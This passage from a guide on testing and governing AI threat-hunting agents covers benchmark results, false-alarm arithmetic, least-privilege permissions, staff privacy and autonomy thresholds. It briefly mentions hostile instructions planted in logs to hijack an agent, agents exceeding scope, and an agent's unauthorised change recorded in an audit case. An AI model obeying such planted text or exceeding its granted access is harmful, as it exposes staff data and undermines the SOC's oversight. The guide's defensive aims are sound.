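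They argue that an attacking agent can use the money to explore for longer and recover from failed attempts, whereas an investigator that has already overlooked the key field in a log mostly spends it on more searches in the wrong place. The tool-call counts support this. Claude Opus 4.8 made 603 calls over the whole contest, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made more than 4,400 and scored about 20 points lower.

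However, the finding does not hold for every model. GPT-5.5 gained more in defence (6.9 points) than in attack (2.6 points). Claude Opus 4.8 had fewer than nine points left to gain on BOTS at $0.80, so its defensive improvement was bound to be small. A SOC should test whether a larger budget helps its own agent before paying for one.

### Starting from a lead

Tests published since September are more open-ended than a quiz but less so than an open hunt. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on newer models. It reconstructs 56 intrusions from published reports, with 16.4 million log records in total, and uses ten of the intrusions for its main comparison. The agent receives three leads and is not told that only one comes from the attack. It must report what the attacker did and cite the log records that prove each action.

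OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra did best of 11 models. Its searches returned enough evidence to prove 75.5% of the actions that could be proved from the logs, compared with 57.9% for the older GPT-5.5 and an average of 44.3%. But its reports cited enough evidence for only 48.2%, so for more than a quarter of the provable actions, the agent found the proof but left it out of the report. In the 43 cases with at least three provable actions, none of its reports covered all of them.

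Wang and colleagues then changed which logs the agents could search. When they kept only the records from laptops and servers, the reports' average coverage fell by 1.6 points. However, the new reports failed to prove 35.5% of the actions proved in the earlier ones, even though the remaining logs still held the necessary evidence. Newly covered actions offset most of this loss. One agent queried a missing web log and never found the server records that showed the same event. A good score on one organisation's logs may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on another's.

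*LEGION* (2026), by Amouyal, Glick and colleagues at the security company Legion Security, tests agents on 74 attack scenarios hidden in two simulated companies, alongside harmless lookalikes such as logins by travelling employees. The agent starts from a single alert with very little detail. Five agent designs using GPT-5.5 reported 82% to 88% of the attack's indicators, such as network addresses and web domains. Their precision was 61% to 72%, so roughly a third of the indicators they reported had nothing to do with the attack. Tripling the number of lookalikes made little difference.

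The agents were much weaker on slow attacks. In invoice fraud that ran over several weeks, they reached between 38% and 75% of the conclusions a competent investigator should reach. In another scenario, which resembles the invented case of Dana and PDF Sync, a victim approves a malicious app that then removes data gradually. The agents surfaced only 44% of the attack events. They tended to find the first suspicious event but fail to trace what followed. They also struggled with employees who download many files before resigning, because each action is legitimate and only a comparison with normal behaviour reveals the theft.

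Even these tests give the agent an alert or a lead to start from. In *SecRespond* (2026), which covers ten compromised cloud machines, agents could report the problems that alerts had exposed but had difficulty examining the machine's disk on their own initiative, as a threat hunter must.

### What structured steps add

One possible remedy is to give the agent less freedom. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents CyberTeam, a benchmark that orders 30 tasks so that each follows the ones it depends on. The agent identifies who is behind a threat and how it behaves before ranking its urgency and recommending a response. For each task, the agent uses some of nine modules that do fixed jobs, such as extracting names and addresses from text or mapping a behaviour to a standard category. It can still choose which tasks to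 perform at each stage.

Meng and colleagues report that models did better with these steps than with open-ended reasoning. However, their material consists largely of vulnerability databases and threat reports, where somebody has already described the threat. The result supports using structured steps to analyse a known threat, but is only indirect evidence that they help find an unknown one.

Too much structure also hurts performance. Amouyal and colleagues found that agents did significantly better in their scenarios than fixed playbooks written by experts. Wang and colleagues ran one model, MiniMax-M3, in four agent frameworks, and their results hint that structure helps more with keeping proof than with finding it. The model retrieved proof for fewer actions in a framework called Ref-ReAct than in OpenAI's Codex (36.5% against 42.8%), but its reports proved more actions because it kept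 88.6% of what it had found, compared with 69.0% in Codex.

This suggests that a SOC could require the agent to check which logs exist before it starts, cite records for every claim and go through a list of tactics before it stops. The model should probably still choose which query to write next. Simbian has a commercial interest in arguing for a harness, but its argument is plausible for these required steps.

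### Why most findings can be false

Nearly all the attack scenarios above contain something to find. In practice, a hunt may cover weeks of records in which almost everything is harmless, so a good score on these scenarios doesn't by itself show that an agent can hunt well in a real network.

Suppose an agent searches 100,000 records, of which 20 are malicious. Its recall is 50%, so it flags 10 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 99,980 harmless records, or about 100. The analyst receives about 110 flagged records, of which 10 are malicious, so precision is only about 9% despite the low error rate on harmless records.

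| Change to the example | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| The agent finds every malicious record | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| There is no intruder | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold helps the analyst a great deal more than perfect recall, which hardly helps. The example's malicious share of 0.02% is not extreme. Attack records make up less than 0.07% of the data from Wang and colleagues, who also cite a measurement from one real SOC in which only 0.01% of network alerts came from true attacks.

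*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a result much like the example. In one task, models searched 64,234 lines of computer activity for four cases in which an attacker had set up lasting access. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found all four but also reported 34 false ones. About nine in ten of its findings were wrong, even though its false-alarm rate was only 0.05%. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed one of the four and reported three false ones, a result most analysts would prefer. These models are now old, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms, but when attacks are this rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most findings wrong.

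Anand and colleagues also tested models on periods with no attack. They split the harmless records from one dataset into 145 blocks and asked the models whether each block showed an attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 116 blocks and GPT-5 flagged 12. Unusual file names and bursts of activity often triggered these false alarms. Smaller models matched or beat larger ones on several tasks.

Fixed rules can be even less precise than AI models. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) gave three models and several sets of rules the raw logs of malicious programs running in a test environment. For suspicious files, two of the rule sets had precisions of 7% and 40%, while the models averaged 80%. But the models found only 25% to 31% of indicators across all kinds, because they overlooked the ordinary-looking traces that a careful intruder leaves, such as changes in a legitimate program's folder.

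Precision also depends on what is counted. An agent may group 100 wrongly flagged records into five findings, which an analyst can check in a morning. A precision figure means little unless the vendor says whether it counts records, findings or whole incidents, and how common real attacks were in the data. Microsoft reports precision of over 85% for its continuous agent, for example, but that agent starts with incidents Defender has already created. Real attacks should be far more common there than in raw logs, so the same agent would probably have lower precision in an open hunt.

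### What vendors' figures leave out

Accuracy is even less helpful. In the example above, an agent that flagged nothing would be right about 99,980 of 100,000 records, giving it 99.98% accuracy and zero recall. Simbian claims 95% accuracy in customers' networks but does not say what it counted.

Vendors quote time savings more often than any other result, but these figures usually leave out the time people spend checking the agent's work. Dropzone says a manual hunt takes 10 to 20 hours. If an agent does the hunt but returns 100 false findings, and an analyst needs ten minutes to dismiss each, the checking takes almost 17 hours. At that rate, checking the nine findings in Dropzone's own example would take an hour and a half. The saving therefore depends almost entirely on the number of findings to check, which the headline figure omits.

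The comparison itself can also mislead. A SOC that used to run two hunts a month and now runs 40 has not saved the labour of 38 hunts, because nobody was going to do them. The wider coverage may be more valuable than saved labour, but only if the hunts would find an intruder, which a time-saving figure does not measure. An agent that stops looking early saves more hours than one that continues, and the cost of a missed intruder appears months later in a different budget.

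A buyer should ask the vendor for the agent's recall on attacks it had not seen before, the number of false findings per week on a quiet network, and the minutes of human review that went into each finding. The buyer can measure these if the vendor can't supply them.

### Running a local test

The test agent should have read-only access, so it can't lock a real account in response to a simulated attack. Someone outside the hunting team should choose the cases and keep the answers. That person should also set the pass mark before the first run, since it is tempting to lower the mark afterwards.

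The easiest way to start is to replay past incidents. The tester restores the logs from the time of each incident and removes anything that would reveal the answer, including alerts, tickets, analysts' notes and any lessons in the agent's memory. Dana's case at the invented manufacturer would make a good replay. The tester would supply the records from 17 October to 16 November without the VPN log, and check whether the agent finds the mailbox rule and reports that the VPN log is missing. Replays need old data, so a SOC that stores logs for 90 days should save a copy of them after every confirmed incident.

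Past incidents are biased towards attacks that somebody noticed, so the tester plants harmless simulated attacks to correct for this. Anand and colleagues built many of theirs from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small scripts that simulate ATT&CK techniques. A tester might create a hidden mailbox rule on a spare account and approve a harmless cloud app a week later. The accounts and files need ordinary names, because an agent will quickly find one called "redteam-test". Several attacks should unfold over weeks or use legitimate access, because Amouyal and colleagues' agents struggled most with these. The tester keeps a list of everything planted and removes all of it at the end. The same exercise should include tests in which the logs contain hostile instructions to the agent.

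About half of the hunts should cover clean periods, so that the agent can't assume there is always something to find. Old false alarms are a useful source for these hunts. Anand and colleagues took five from another detection system and built harmless cases around them. A person must investigate each finding before scoring it as false, because no period is certain to be clean and the agent may have found a real intruder.

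Human hunters should work on some of the same cases as the agent, with the same logs, hunt definition and time limit. Without their results, a recall of 60% is hard to judge, since the SOC's own staff might manage 40% or 90%. Published work is little help, and Amouyal and colleagues say their comparison with people is still under way. Whoever grades the reports should not know which ones the agent wrote.

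| What to record | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Recall | Attacks found, overall and for each tactic |
| Extent | Share of each attack's steps that the report proves with cited records |
| False findings | Number per clean week |
| Missing data | Gaps the agent reported, out of those the tester created |
| Human effort | Minutes to check every finding, including the false ones |

A small test gives only a rough estimate of an agent's recall, the share of attacks it finds. If an agent finds 14 of 20 attacks, its measured recall is 70%, but its true recall on attacks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. A test of this size can rule out a very poor agent but can't show which of two decent ones is better. The tester should also run each hunt several times, because the agent may miss an attack in one run that it finds in another. Repeated runs of one attack show how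 consistent the agent is, but they don't replace testing it on a wider range of attacks.

Microsoft has said it will offer benchmarks tailored to the threats in each customer's environment. These could save a good deal of work, but a customer who uses them to judge a Microsoft agent would be relying on Microsoft for both the agent and the test, and should therefore keep some test cases private.

The SOC needs to repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the available logs change. Scores can also change while the model name stays the same. Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on BOTS before and after OpenAI verified their account, and its score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna also dropped by more than 12 points each. The researchers could not say whether the verification, a change on OpenAI's servers or something else was responsible. Running a short set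 of private cases every month would give a SOC a chance to notice such a drop before an intruder benefits from it.

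## Setting what the agent may read, and under which identity

A hunting agent that has passed its tests needs access to real records. Least privilege is harder to apply to the agent than to a backup script, which reads the same folders every night. The agent chooses its own queries, so nobody can say beforehand exactly which records it will need. But the SOC knows which hunts it wants the agent to run, and can work out most of the necessary access from those.

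### From hunts to permissions

1. List the hunts the agent should run over the next few months.
2. For each hunt, write down the records it needs, and whether it needs the text of messages and files or only records about them.
3. Grant read access to one source at a time, and check each grant with a test query.
4. Limit how far back the agent can search and how much it can query in a day.
5. Set a date to review the grants.

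A hunt may need very little content, such as the text of emails. In Dana's case, the agent used mailbox changes, logins, link clicks, app permissions and file server records, and an analyst supplied the VPN log. The agent had to know who sent the phishing email and when Dana clicked the link, but it never queried the text of a message. The invented manufacturer could therefore give it records about all 2,000 mailboxes without letting it open any mail. An analyst can read the phishing email if necessary.

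The test query in step 3 matters because missing access can be mistaken for a lack of suspicious activity. BenjiSec (2025), in *Managing Microsoft Sentinel and Microsoft Defender XDR permissions in Microsoft Defender portal*, describes an incident with 24 alerts, where a user with permission to see five of them sees an incident with only five alerts. The portal shows that user a banner about limited permissions, but an agent that queries the same data may get no warning. Whoever grants the access should run the same query from the agent's account and from an administrator's, and compare the row counts.

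For step 4, a limit written in the hunt definition is only an instruction to the model, which may not follow it, so the data store or the product has to enforce the limit. Microsoft does this in its triage agent for data loss prevention, the software that watches for sensitive files leaving a company. An administrator sets how far back the agent looks for alerts, up to 30 days, and analysts can shorten that period but not lengthen it. Google Cloud adjusts its agent's cap of five hunts a day to manage its own computing capacity, so a customer shouldn't count on the cap as a safeguard.

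A limit can also be too tight. Dana's hunt covered 30 days but compared logins with the 60 days before that, so a 30-day cap on all records would have made the comparison impossible. The company could allow 90 days for login and server records and 30 for the rest.

### Five permissions for sorting email

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent is a well-documented example of narrow access. Microsoft lists five permissions for it and tells administrators to restrict all of them to one data source, the email security product Defender for Office 365.

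- **Security Copilot (read)** lets the agent use Security Copilot, the AI service it runs on.
- **Security data basics (read)** lets it see alerts and incidents.
- **Alerts (manage)** lets it classify an alert and follow its status.
- **Email & collaboration metadata (read)** gives it data about reported emails, such as the sender.
- **Email & collaboration content (read)** lets it read the emails themselves.

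Two of these permissions allow more than the job requires. According to Microsoft's 2024 list of permissions, "Alerts (manage)" also lets its holder start automated investigations, run scans and collect packages of evidence from devices. The content permission also covers emails that haven't been reported.

Microsoft has since created a narrower alternative. *Granular email content access with unified RBAC* (VipulPandey, 2026) describes a permission that lets its holder open an email only if it is tied to an alert. At first it covers emails that employees have reported as malicious or junk, which include every email the Phishing Triage Agent examines. The post presents the permission as a tool for junior analysts, and the agent's setup instructions ask for the general content permission, so a customer who prefers the narrower one should test whether the agent works with it.

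### What identity alerts, cloud alerts and hunting add

Microsoft documents the access its triage agent needs for each type of alert. The hunting rows below are inferences, mostly from the roles that human analysts need for the same data.

| Job | Permissions | Data sources | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported emails | The five above | Defender for Office 365 | Documented |
| Identity alerts | Security Copilot (read), Security data basics (read), Alerts (manage) | Adds Defender for Identity and Defender for Cloud Apps | Documented |
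| Cloud alerts | The same three as for identity alerts | Adds Defender for Cloud | Documented |
| Hunting in Defender | Security Copilot (read), Security data basics (read), Email & collaboration metadata (read) | Adds Defender for Endpoint, which covers laptops and servers | Inferred |
| Hunting in Sentinel | Microsoft Sentinel Reader | Each Sentinel workspace (a separate store of logs) that the hunts need | Role documented for people; use by an agent inferred |
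| Hunting in other logs, such as the VPN's | Read access to a copy in the SIEM | Only the logs a listed hunt needs | Inferred |

Handling identity and cloud alerts requires no permissions beyond those for the email job. The list of data sources does grow, and the records that "Security data basics (read)" exposes depend on that list. A reviewer who compares only permission names would see no change as the agent expands from email to logins and cloud systems. Because one agent handles all three alert types, a customer who turns them all on also ends up with one account that can read email text, login alerts and cloud alerts.

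According to BenjiSec's post, "Security data basics (read)" and "Alerts (manage)" are enough to query any hunting table. The row for hunting in Defender adds the metadata permission because Microsoft's *Advanced Hunting Permissions update* (2024) changed the access rules for the email tables, and the 2024 permission list ties email data in hunts to that permission. The row also omits "Alerts (manage)" because BenjiSec's role is for people who also manage alerts, which an agent that only searches doesn't need to do.

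To save time, an administrator may pick a ready-made role instead. BenjiSec advises against the general roles in Entra, Microsoft's login and identity system, because they give access to many Microsoft portals besides Defender. Entra bars agents from the most dangerous roles, such as Global Administrator. Microsoft says only lower-privileged roles are available to agents, but its list of permitted roles includes Global Reader, which can view settings across the company's Microsoft services, and Exchange Administrator, which can manage the mail system.

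The cloud platform Azure has its own roles, and *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (Compass Security, 2026) found no restriction on which of them an agent could receive, including Owner, which gives full control of a resource. Entra's list of forbidden roles will prevent some serious mistakes, but the SOC still has to choose a narrow role itself.

### How much a hunter should see

The case for wide access is that an attack can look harmless in any single system. In Dana's case, the click, the login and the file server visit could each pass for ordinary work until the agent connected them.

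Test results give this argument only limited support. When Wang and colleagues limited agents to records from laptops and servers, average coverage of the attacks fell by only 1.6 points. But their test gave the agents leads to start from, and a hunter without a lead probably depends more on having several sources.

Wide access also makes the agent's account a valuable target. The records it can read show which accounts have administrator rights, which machines lack protection, and sometimes a password typed into a command. If the account can also read email content, an attacker who steals it can read staff messages too. An attacker may not need to steal the account if text in the logs can steer the agent.

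A sensible compromise is to let the agent read many sources but little content. It can see that one address sent another a message containing a link, but it can't read the text. If a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox and writes "please use our new bank account", the message comes from a genuine address and may have no link or attachment, so the agent will probably miss it. The SOC can cover part of that gap with a separate triage agent that opens only reported emails, and accept the risk that nobody reports the message.

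### An account of its own, or an employee's

When administrators set up one of Microsoft's agents, they often choose between creating an agent identity and connecting an existing user account. Microsoft recommends creating an agent identity because it makes the agent's actions easier to audit and limits the damage if someone compromises the account. Its documentation of key concepts marks regular user accounts as "not recommended for AI agents".

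Suppose the alternative is the account of Priya, an analyst.

| | Agent identity | Priya's account |
|---|---|---|
| Whose permissions apply? | The agent's | Priya's, including any she gains later |
| Whose name is in the log? | The agent's | Priya's |
| What if the password expires? | The identity has no password of its own | The agent stops until someone renews the login |
| What if Priya leaves? | The agent keeps running, but someone else must take responsibility for it | The agent stops when the company disables her account |

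The strongest reason not to run the agent under Priya's account is the log. If it shows her account reading 40,000 mailbox records at three in the morning, the SOC can't easily tell whether Priya, the agent or somebody with her password did it. The company may also be tempted to keep her account open after she leaves because the hunts depend on it.

A user account created only for the agent solves part of the problem because it has its own name and permissions. But its login can still expire, so Microsoft suggests a distant expiry date and close monitoring. Such an account also can't use the company's system for granting administrator rights temporarily. This leaves a permanently active account with a long-lived login, which security teams normally try to get rid of.

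Even when an agent has its own identity, the audit log may not show that it is an agent. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber works through a scenario from May 2026 in which an agent called Agent001 made an unauthorised change. The audit record named the agent but labelled it "notAgentic" and omitted the network address. Graeber had to match the record by time with an activity log, which led to the login record that identified Agent001 as an agent. Entra's agent identities were still in preview then, so Microsoft may have fixed the label since. A SOC should still keep the audit, activity and login logs, and note the identity's permanent identifier as well as its display name, which Microsoft says can change.

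An agent identity doesn't remove the risk of stolen credentials. It gets its login through a blueprint, the template from which an organisation creates agents of one kind. According to Graeber, anyone who obtains the blueprint's credentials can log in as its agents. An organisation that builds its own agent therefore has to guard these credentials at least as carefully as a password.

An agent identity can have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for it. Microsoft lets sponsors request access for the agent and take part in approvals. Naming the hunting team as sponsor is safer than naming a single person, because the team will still exist after that person leaves.

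Giving an agent a person's access makes more sense when that person is present. Microsoft's Security Analyst Agent works under the identity of the analyst who sets it up and needs that analyst's read access to the data. If nobody specifies a data source and the agent can't get the data from Defender, even if the cause is a permission problem, it tries Sentinel. So if a company blocks the analyst from a set of records in Defender but leaves a copy open to her in Sentinel, the agent may read the copy.

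### Separate credentials for reading and changing

A hunting agent sometimes draws the wrong conclusion, and it reads a lot of text written by outsiders, which could be used to hijack it. If its credentials only allow reading, a mistake or a hijacking can expose data but can't disable the payroll account. Any attempt by the reading account to change something is suspicious, so the SOC can easily write a detection rule for it. If the agent uses separate credentials to make changes, the SOC can revoke those when the changes go wrong and keep the agent hunting during an incident.

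Defender's permissions already make much of this possible. Response actions need the "Response (manage)" permission, which the triage agent doesn't have. The agent isn't read-only, however, because its "Alerts (manage)" permission lets it close alerts. Microsoft Entra similarly lets an agent receive permission to read every user's profile across an organisation, but rejects permission to edit them.

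Another Microsoft agent, which helps run cloud systems, can work under a read-only identity. When it needs to change something, it can temporarily use a person's permissions, but only someone with a special administrator role can authorise this. This is less safe if the administrator's permissions go far beyond what the change requires. A hunting system could instead keep its write credentials in a separate program that accepts only a few exact requests, such as isolating one named laptop. The approval rules would determine whether that program must wait for a person to confirm a request.

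Some newer controls adjust these permissions while the agent runs. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) describes a Microsoft control that can block an agent from writing when the risk rises, while still letting it read. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) reports a related feature that gives an agent only the authority an approved task needs, and only until the task ends. Both were part of an October announcement, and neither report includes test results. Permissions are harder to fit to a hunt than to a task like processing an expense claim, because the agent may need a new source halfway through.

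### Staff privacy and data protection

Even without the text of messages, security records reveal a lot about employees. They show when someone starts work, where they log in from and who they email, and the subject line of an email to HR may disclose an illness.

Microsoft's data loss prevention agent receives roles that let it view and download file contents. An administrator can also let it send the last person who edited a file a chat message asking them to remove the sensitive information. One-click setup leaves these messages off but puts every policy in scope.

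Where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, an employer needs a legal basis for this processing, must tell staff about it, and may use only the personal data that the purpose requires. The regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest, which helps to justify a search for intruders but wouldn't cover a manager checking who arrives late. If the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people, as systematic monitoring of staff with new technology often is, the employer must assess its impact before starting. In Germany the works council, which represents employees, also has a say in introducing systems that can monitor them.

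Advance notice of monitoring matters in court. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had dismissed him after reading his private chat messages. It faulted the Romanian courts for not establishing whether the employer had told him beforehand that it might monitor his messages.

Each hunt definition should state the purpose and ban the use of results to assess employees' performance. A company can also replace names with codes before the agent reads the records. Queries that link an account across systems still work if each person has the same code in all of them, and an analyst can restore a name once a finding justifies it. The agent's transcripts and saved results need a deletion date, or they will outlast the logs they came from.

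Supervising the agent raises a further privacy concern. Microsoft tells customers to give the group that monitors the triage agent permissions at least equal to the agent's, since the group otherwise couldn't check the agent's evidence. Each source added for the agent therefore becomes readable by several people too. This is a good reason to keep message text out of a general hunting agent's reach and to have the data-protection officer review the permission table before the SOC grants any access.

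### Data location, business units and connected tools

Records stored in Frankfurt may leave Germany if the language model that reads them runs elsewhere. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area. Petri's *How Does Microsoft’s New Security Copilot Agent Detect Hidden Threats?* reports that Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent operates in region-specific environments. A buyer should ask any vendor to state in the contract where the model runs, where the agent's queries and answers are stored, and which support staff can see them.

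A group that owns a bank and a chain of shops may have to keep the two businesses' data separate. In Microsoft's products, an administrator can limit a role to certain groups of devices. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio, a German IT company, the administrator can also limit it to certain cloud, Sentinel and identity scopes. Google Cloud's hunting agent prompts the user to choose which environment to search if the customer has divided its data. The simplest arrangement is one agent identity for each business unit. This separation makes it harder to follow an attacker who moves from the shops to the bank, but the two teams can exchange a short list of suspicious addresses without sharing their logs.

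Connected tools widen an agent's access in ways that Defender's permission list may not show. Microsoft Perception links to other providers through more than 500 connectors, according to Business Standard, and Microsoft says three of its agents can now use data from certain outside vendors. A connector may have credentials in the other product, so someone has to check its permissions there. Data can also flow outwards when an agent looks up a suspicious file with an outside service, since the request may contain an employee's name or the title of a confidential document.

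TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) advises security teams to start with narrow permissions and examine the tools and data each agent uses. It seems wise to add connectors one at a time, as with any other source. Agents from outside vendors deserve the same care. Microsoft says some of them need a Global Administrator's approval before setup. Someone with that much authority can easily approve more access than the hunts require.

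### Agents that are already switched on

This procedure assumes that somebody decides to deploy the agent, which isn't always the case. Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent runs in the background of Defender and needs no setup, though Microsoft has said that customers will be able to disable it once it is generally available. In November 2025 Microsoft began to extend Security Copilot to all customers with its Microsoft 365 E5 licence, with 30 days' notice before activation. A company could therefore acquire an agent that reads across its security data without choosing an identity or a role for it.

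Other agents take very little effort to start. Anyone with the right access can run the Security Analyst Agent without setup. For the data loss prevention agent, Microsoft shows administrators and analysts a banner with a start button. If one of them has the necessary roles and accepts the defaults, within an hour the agent starts working through the past 30 days of alerts.

A SOC should keep a list of every agent in its security products, including any that staff don't remember installing, recording what data each agent can read and who is responsible for it. The 30-day notice is a good time to do this for Security Copilot. If the company can't establish what an agent reads, or hasn't finished its privacy assessment, it should switch the agent off until it has done both.

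### Reviewing the grants

Three months is a reasonable interval between reviews of the agent's access, with an extra review whenever the SOC adds a connector or a type of alert, or the agent's sponsor changes. The reviewer checks which hunts have used each data source since the last review. The SOC withdraws access to any source that no hunt used, unless a hunt planned for the next quarter needs it. The reviewer should also look for queries that belong to no hunt, which may come from the agent going outside its scope or from someone else using its account.

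Changes to the agent's role between reviews are easy to miss. BenjiSec notes that one of Defender's hunting tables records when someone creates, edits or deletes a role, so the SOC can write a detection rule that alerts it when the agent's role changes. After withdrawing any access, the SOC should rerun a few of its private test cases. If the agent no longer finds Dana's mailbox rule, the SOC has removed access the agent needed.

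## Deciding which actions the agent may take alone

A SOC that gives an agent write credentials must still decide when the agent may use them without human approval. This is easier to decide separately for each action. For example, a company might let an agent end a suspicious login session at any hour but require a person to approve any change to the payroll account.

### Five levels of autonomy

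The options form a ladder, with the least autonomy in the top row.

| Level | What the agent does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | Describes what it found | Nothing changes |
| Recommend | Proposes an action, which a person carries out | Nothing changes |
| Act after approval | Prepares the action and waits at an approval gate | Nothing changes |
| Act and allow a veto | Acts, tells a named person at once, and undoes the action if that person objects | The action stands |
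| Act alone within limits | Acts and logs the action for later review | The action stands |

The biggest step is from requiring an analyst's approval to giving the analyst a veto, because it changes what happens when nobody responds. Suppose the agent finds an intruder on a laptop at three in the morning, while the only analyst on shift is busy with another incident. If the agent needs approval to isolate the laptop, the intruder can carry on until the analyst is free. With a veto, the agent isolates the laptop unless the analyst objects, and the owner may find it disconnected in the morning.

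People can veto an agent's action only if they can tell that the agent took it. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a case from spring 2025, taken from a student paper by Marcio Enriquez for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. An employee entered their login details on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise that the restrictions were automatic, so they suspected a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. A notice naming the tool, the finding and how to undo the action would probably have prevented the confusion.

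### Placing actions on the ladder

An action's level depends on how easily someone can undo it, how many people a mistake would affect (the blast radius) and how much harm a delay could cause. The levels below are suggestions for a company like Dana's.

| Action | Undoing it | Who a mistake affects | Cost of waiting | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a login session | The user logs in again | One person | High if the session is stolen | Alone, within limits |
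| Isolate a laptop | Takes minutes | One person | High if malware is spreading | Alone, within limits |
| Disable an employee's account | Takes minutes | One person, or many if that person is an administrator | High while an attacker is using it | Veto |
| Withdraw a cloud app's access to one mailbox | The user approves the app again | One person | High while the app reads mail | Veto |
| Disable a service account | Takes minutes, but staff must rerun failed jobs | Everyone who relies on those jobs | Varies | Approval |
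| Isolate a login server | May take hours to restore normal work | The whole company | Varies | Approval |
| Erase and rebuild a machine | Impossible without a backup | Everyone who uses it | Low once the machine is isolated | Recommend |

The table has no column for confidence because confidence varies from one finding to the next. The same agent may be nearly certain about one laptop and guessing about another.

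Isolation is easy to undo because the software doesn't cut the device off completely. According to CSO Online, Microsoft's automatic isolation blocks most network traffic but keeps the device connected to the security services, and staff can release it at any time. If someone unplugged the network cable instead, the SOC could no longer examine the device remotely.

MSP Today's *The Next SOC Shift Is Here* argues that people will always need to step in where an AI error would be hard to reverse. This is sensible, but some actions, such as closing an alert, are reversible in theory but not in practice. If an agent closes alerts alone, someone should regularly check a sample of them.

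### When acting beats waiting

A short calculation can replace some of the guesswork in that table. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss the company avoids by acting now, and C the cost of a wrong action.

If the agent acts, the threat is false with probability 1 − p, so mistakes cost (1 − p) × C on average. If the agent holds back, the threat is real with probability p, so the average loss is p × L. Acting is better when

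p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Two cases with invented figures show how far it can move.

| | Laptop | Login server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong action (C) | $500 | $400,000 |
| Loss avoided by acting now (L) | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Threshold | 500 / 20,500, about 2.4% | 400,000 / 600,000, about 67% |

If the agent wrongly isolates the laptop, an employee loses an afternoon, while a real infection could spread to the file server. Isolating the login server, however, stops everyone from logging in, whether or not there is an intruder. If the intruder would do $600,000 of damage and the outage costs $400,000, acting saves only $200,000. L should always be the damage prevented minus the cost of the disruption that a justified action causes.

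At a threshold of 2.4%, the agent could isolate 40 healthy laptops for every infected one and the company would still break even, but employees probably wouldn't tolerate so many false isolations. A sales director who loses her laptop three times in a month will demand an exemption, and the $500 doesn't include the risk that an exemption creates. A SOC would be wise to set the laptop threshold well above 2.4%.

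In practice, the agent can usually ask someone instead of acting, and L is then only the damage done while it waits. If an analyst replies within ten minutes and the malware would do $1,000 of damage in that time, the laptop threshold rises to 500 / 1,500, or 33%, assuming the analyst checks the case properly. If nobody will reply until morning, L is $20,000 again and the threshold falls back to 2.4%. An action can therefore reasonably need approval when an analyst is available but not when the agent would have to wait overnight.

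### Where the rule fails

The rule works only if p, the probability that a finding is real, is realistic. An agent is well calibrated if about 90% of the findings it rates at 90% turn out to be real. Suppose an agent rates its findings about login servers at 90%, but only half are real. Isolating a server would then cost $200,000 on average and save $100,000. Overconfidence matters much less for laptops. Even if only 10% of the findings were real, isolating a laptop would save $2,000 on average and cost $450.

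The agent's calibration matters most on systems where a SOC has the least evidence to check it. For laptops, a SOC can group past findings by the agent's stated confidence and count how many in each group were real. For login servers, even eight correct findings out of eight would only show, with 95% confidence, that the agent is right more than 67% of the time, and few companies have eight such intrusions to learn from. A language model's statement that it is "95% confident" can't replace these counts, because the figure may not come from a count of past cases.

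The rule can also fail when p is accurate, if an attacker influences what the agent sees. Enriquez built a test network with 18 users and simulated an attack on it. According to CSO Online, Defender's automatic response disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain. High confidence was justified, because the test did include an attacker. The mistake was in L, since disabling the administrator's account removed the person best placed to respond. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, warns that attackers can use untuned automation this way to delay defenders.

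Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business, describes intruders who forced password changes on administrator accounts and so locked defenders out of their own emergency accounts. An agent that disables administrator accounts without human approval could lock defenders out without the attackers having to do it themselves.

A third problem is that the calculation treats each machine separately. Suppose a routine software update leaves a trace on 2,000 laptops that resembles malware, and the agent gives each laptop a 30% chance of infection. Every laptop exceeds the 2.4% threshold, so the agent isolates them all. But all 2,000 estimates depend on the same guess about what the trace means, so they are either all right or all wrong.

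Isolating every laptop would also stop the company from taking orders, so doing it by mistake might cost $5 million rather than $1 million (2,000 times $500). If isolating them all would save $10 million in a real attack, the threshold for the whole group is 5 / 15, or 33%, so the agent's 30% is no longer enough.

### Caps on the number of actions

A cap on the agent's actions per hour limits how far one error can spread before somebody notices. To set it, the SOC divides the loss it can tolerate by the cost of one wrong action and by the hours until someone will notice. If the company can tolerate a $10,000 loss, each wrong action on a laptop costs $500, and somebody always notices within an hour, the cap is 20 laptops an hour. If noticing takes four hours at weekends, the weekend cap is five laptops an hour.

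That cap would not have helped in Enriquez's test, because the whole network had only 18 accounts. A SOC should also cap the share of each group that the agent may act on. It might let the agent disable at most one in ten accounts in any team, and bar it from disabling the last two working administrator accounts.

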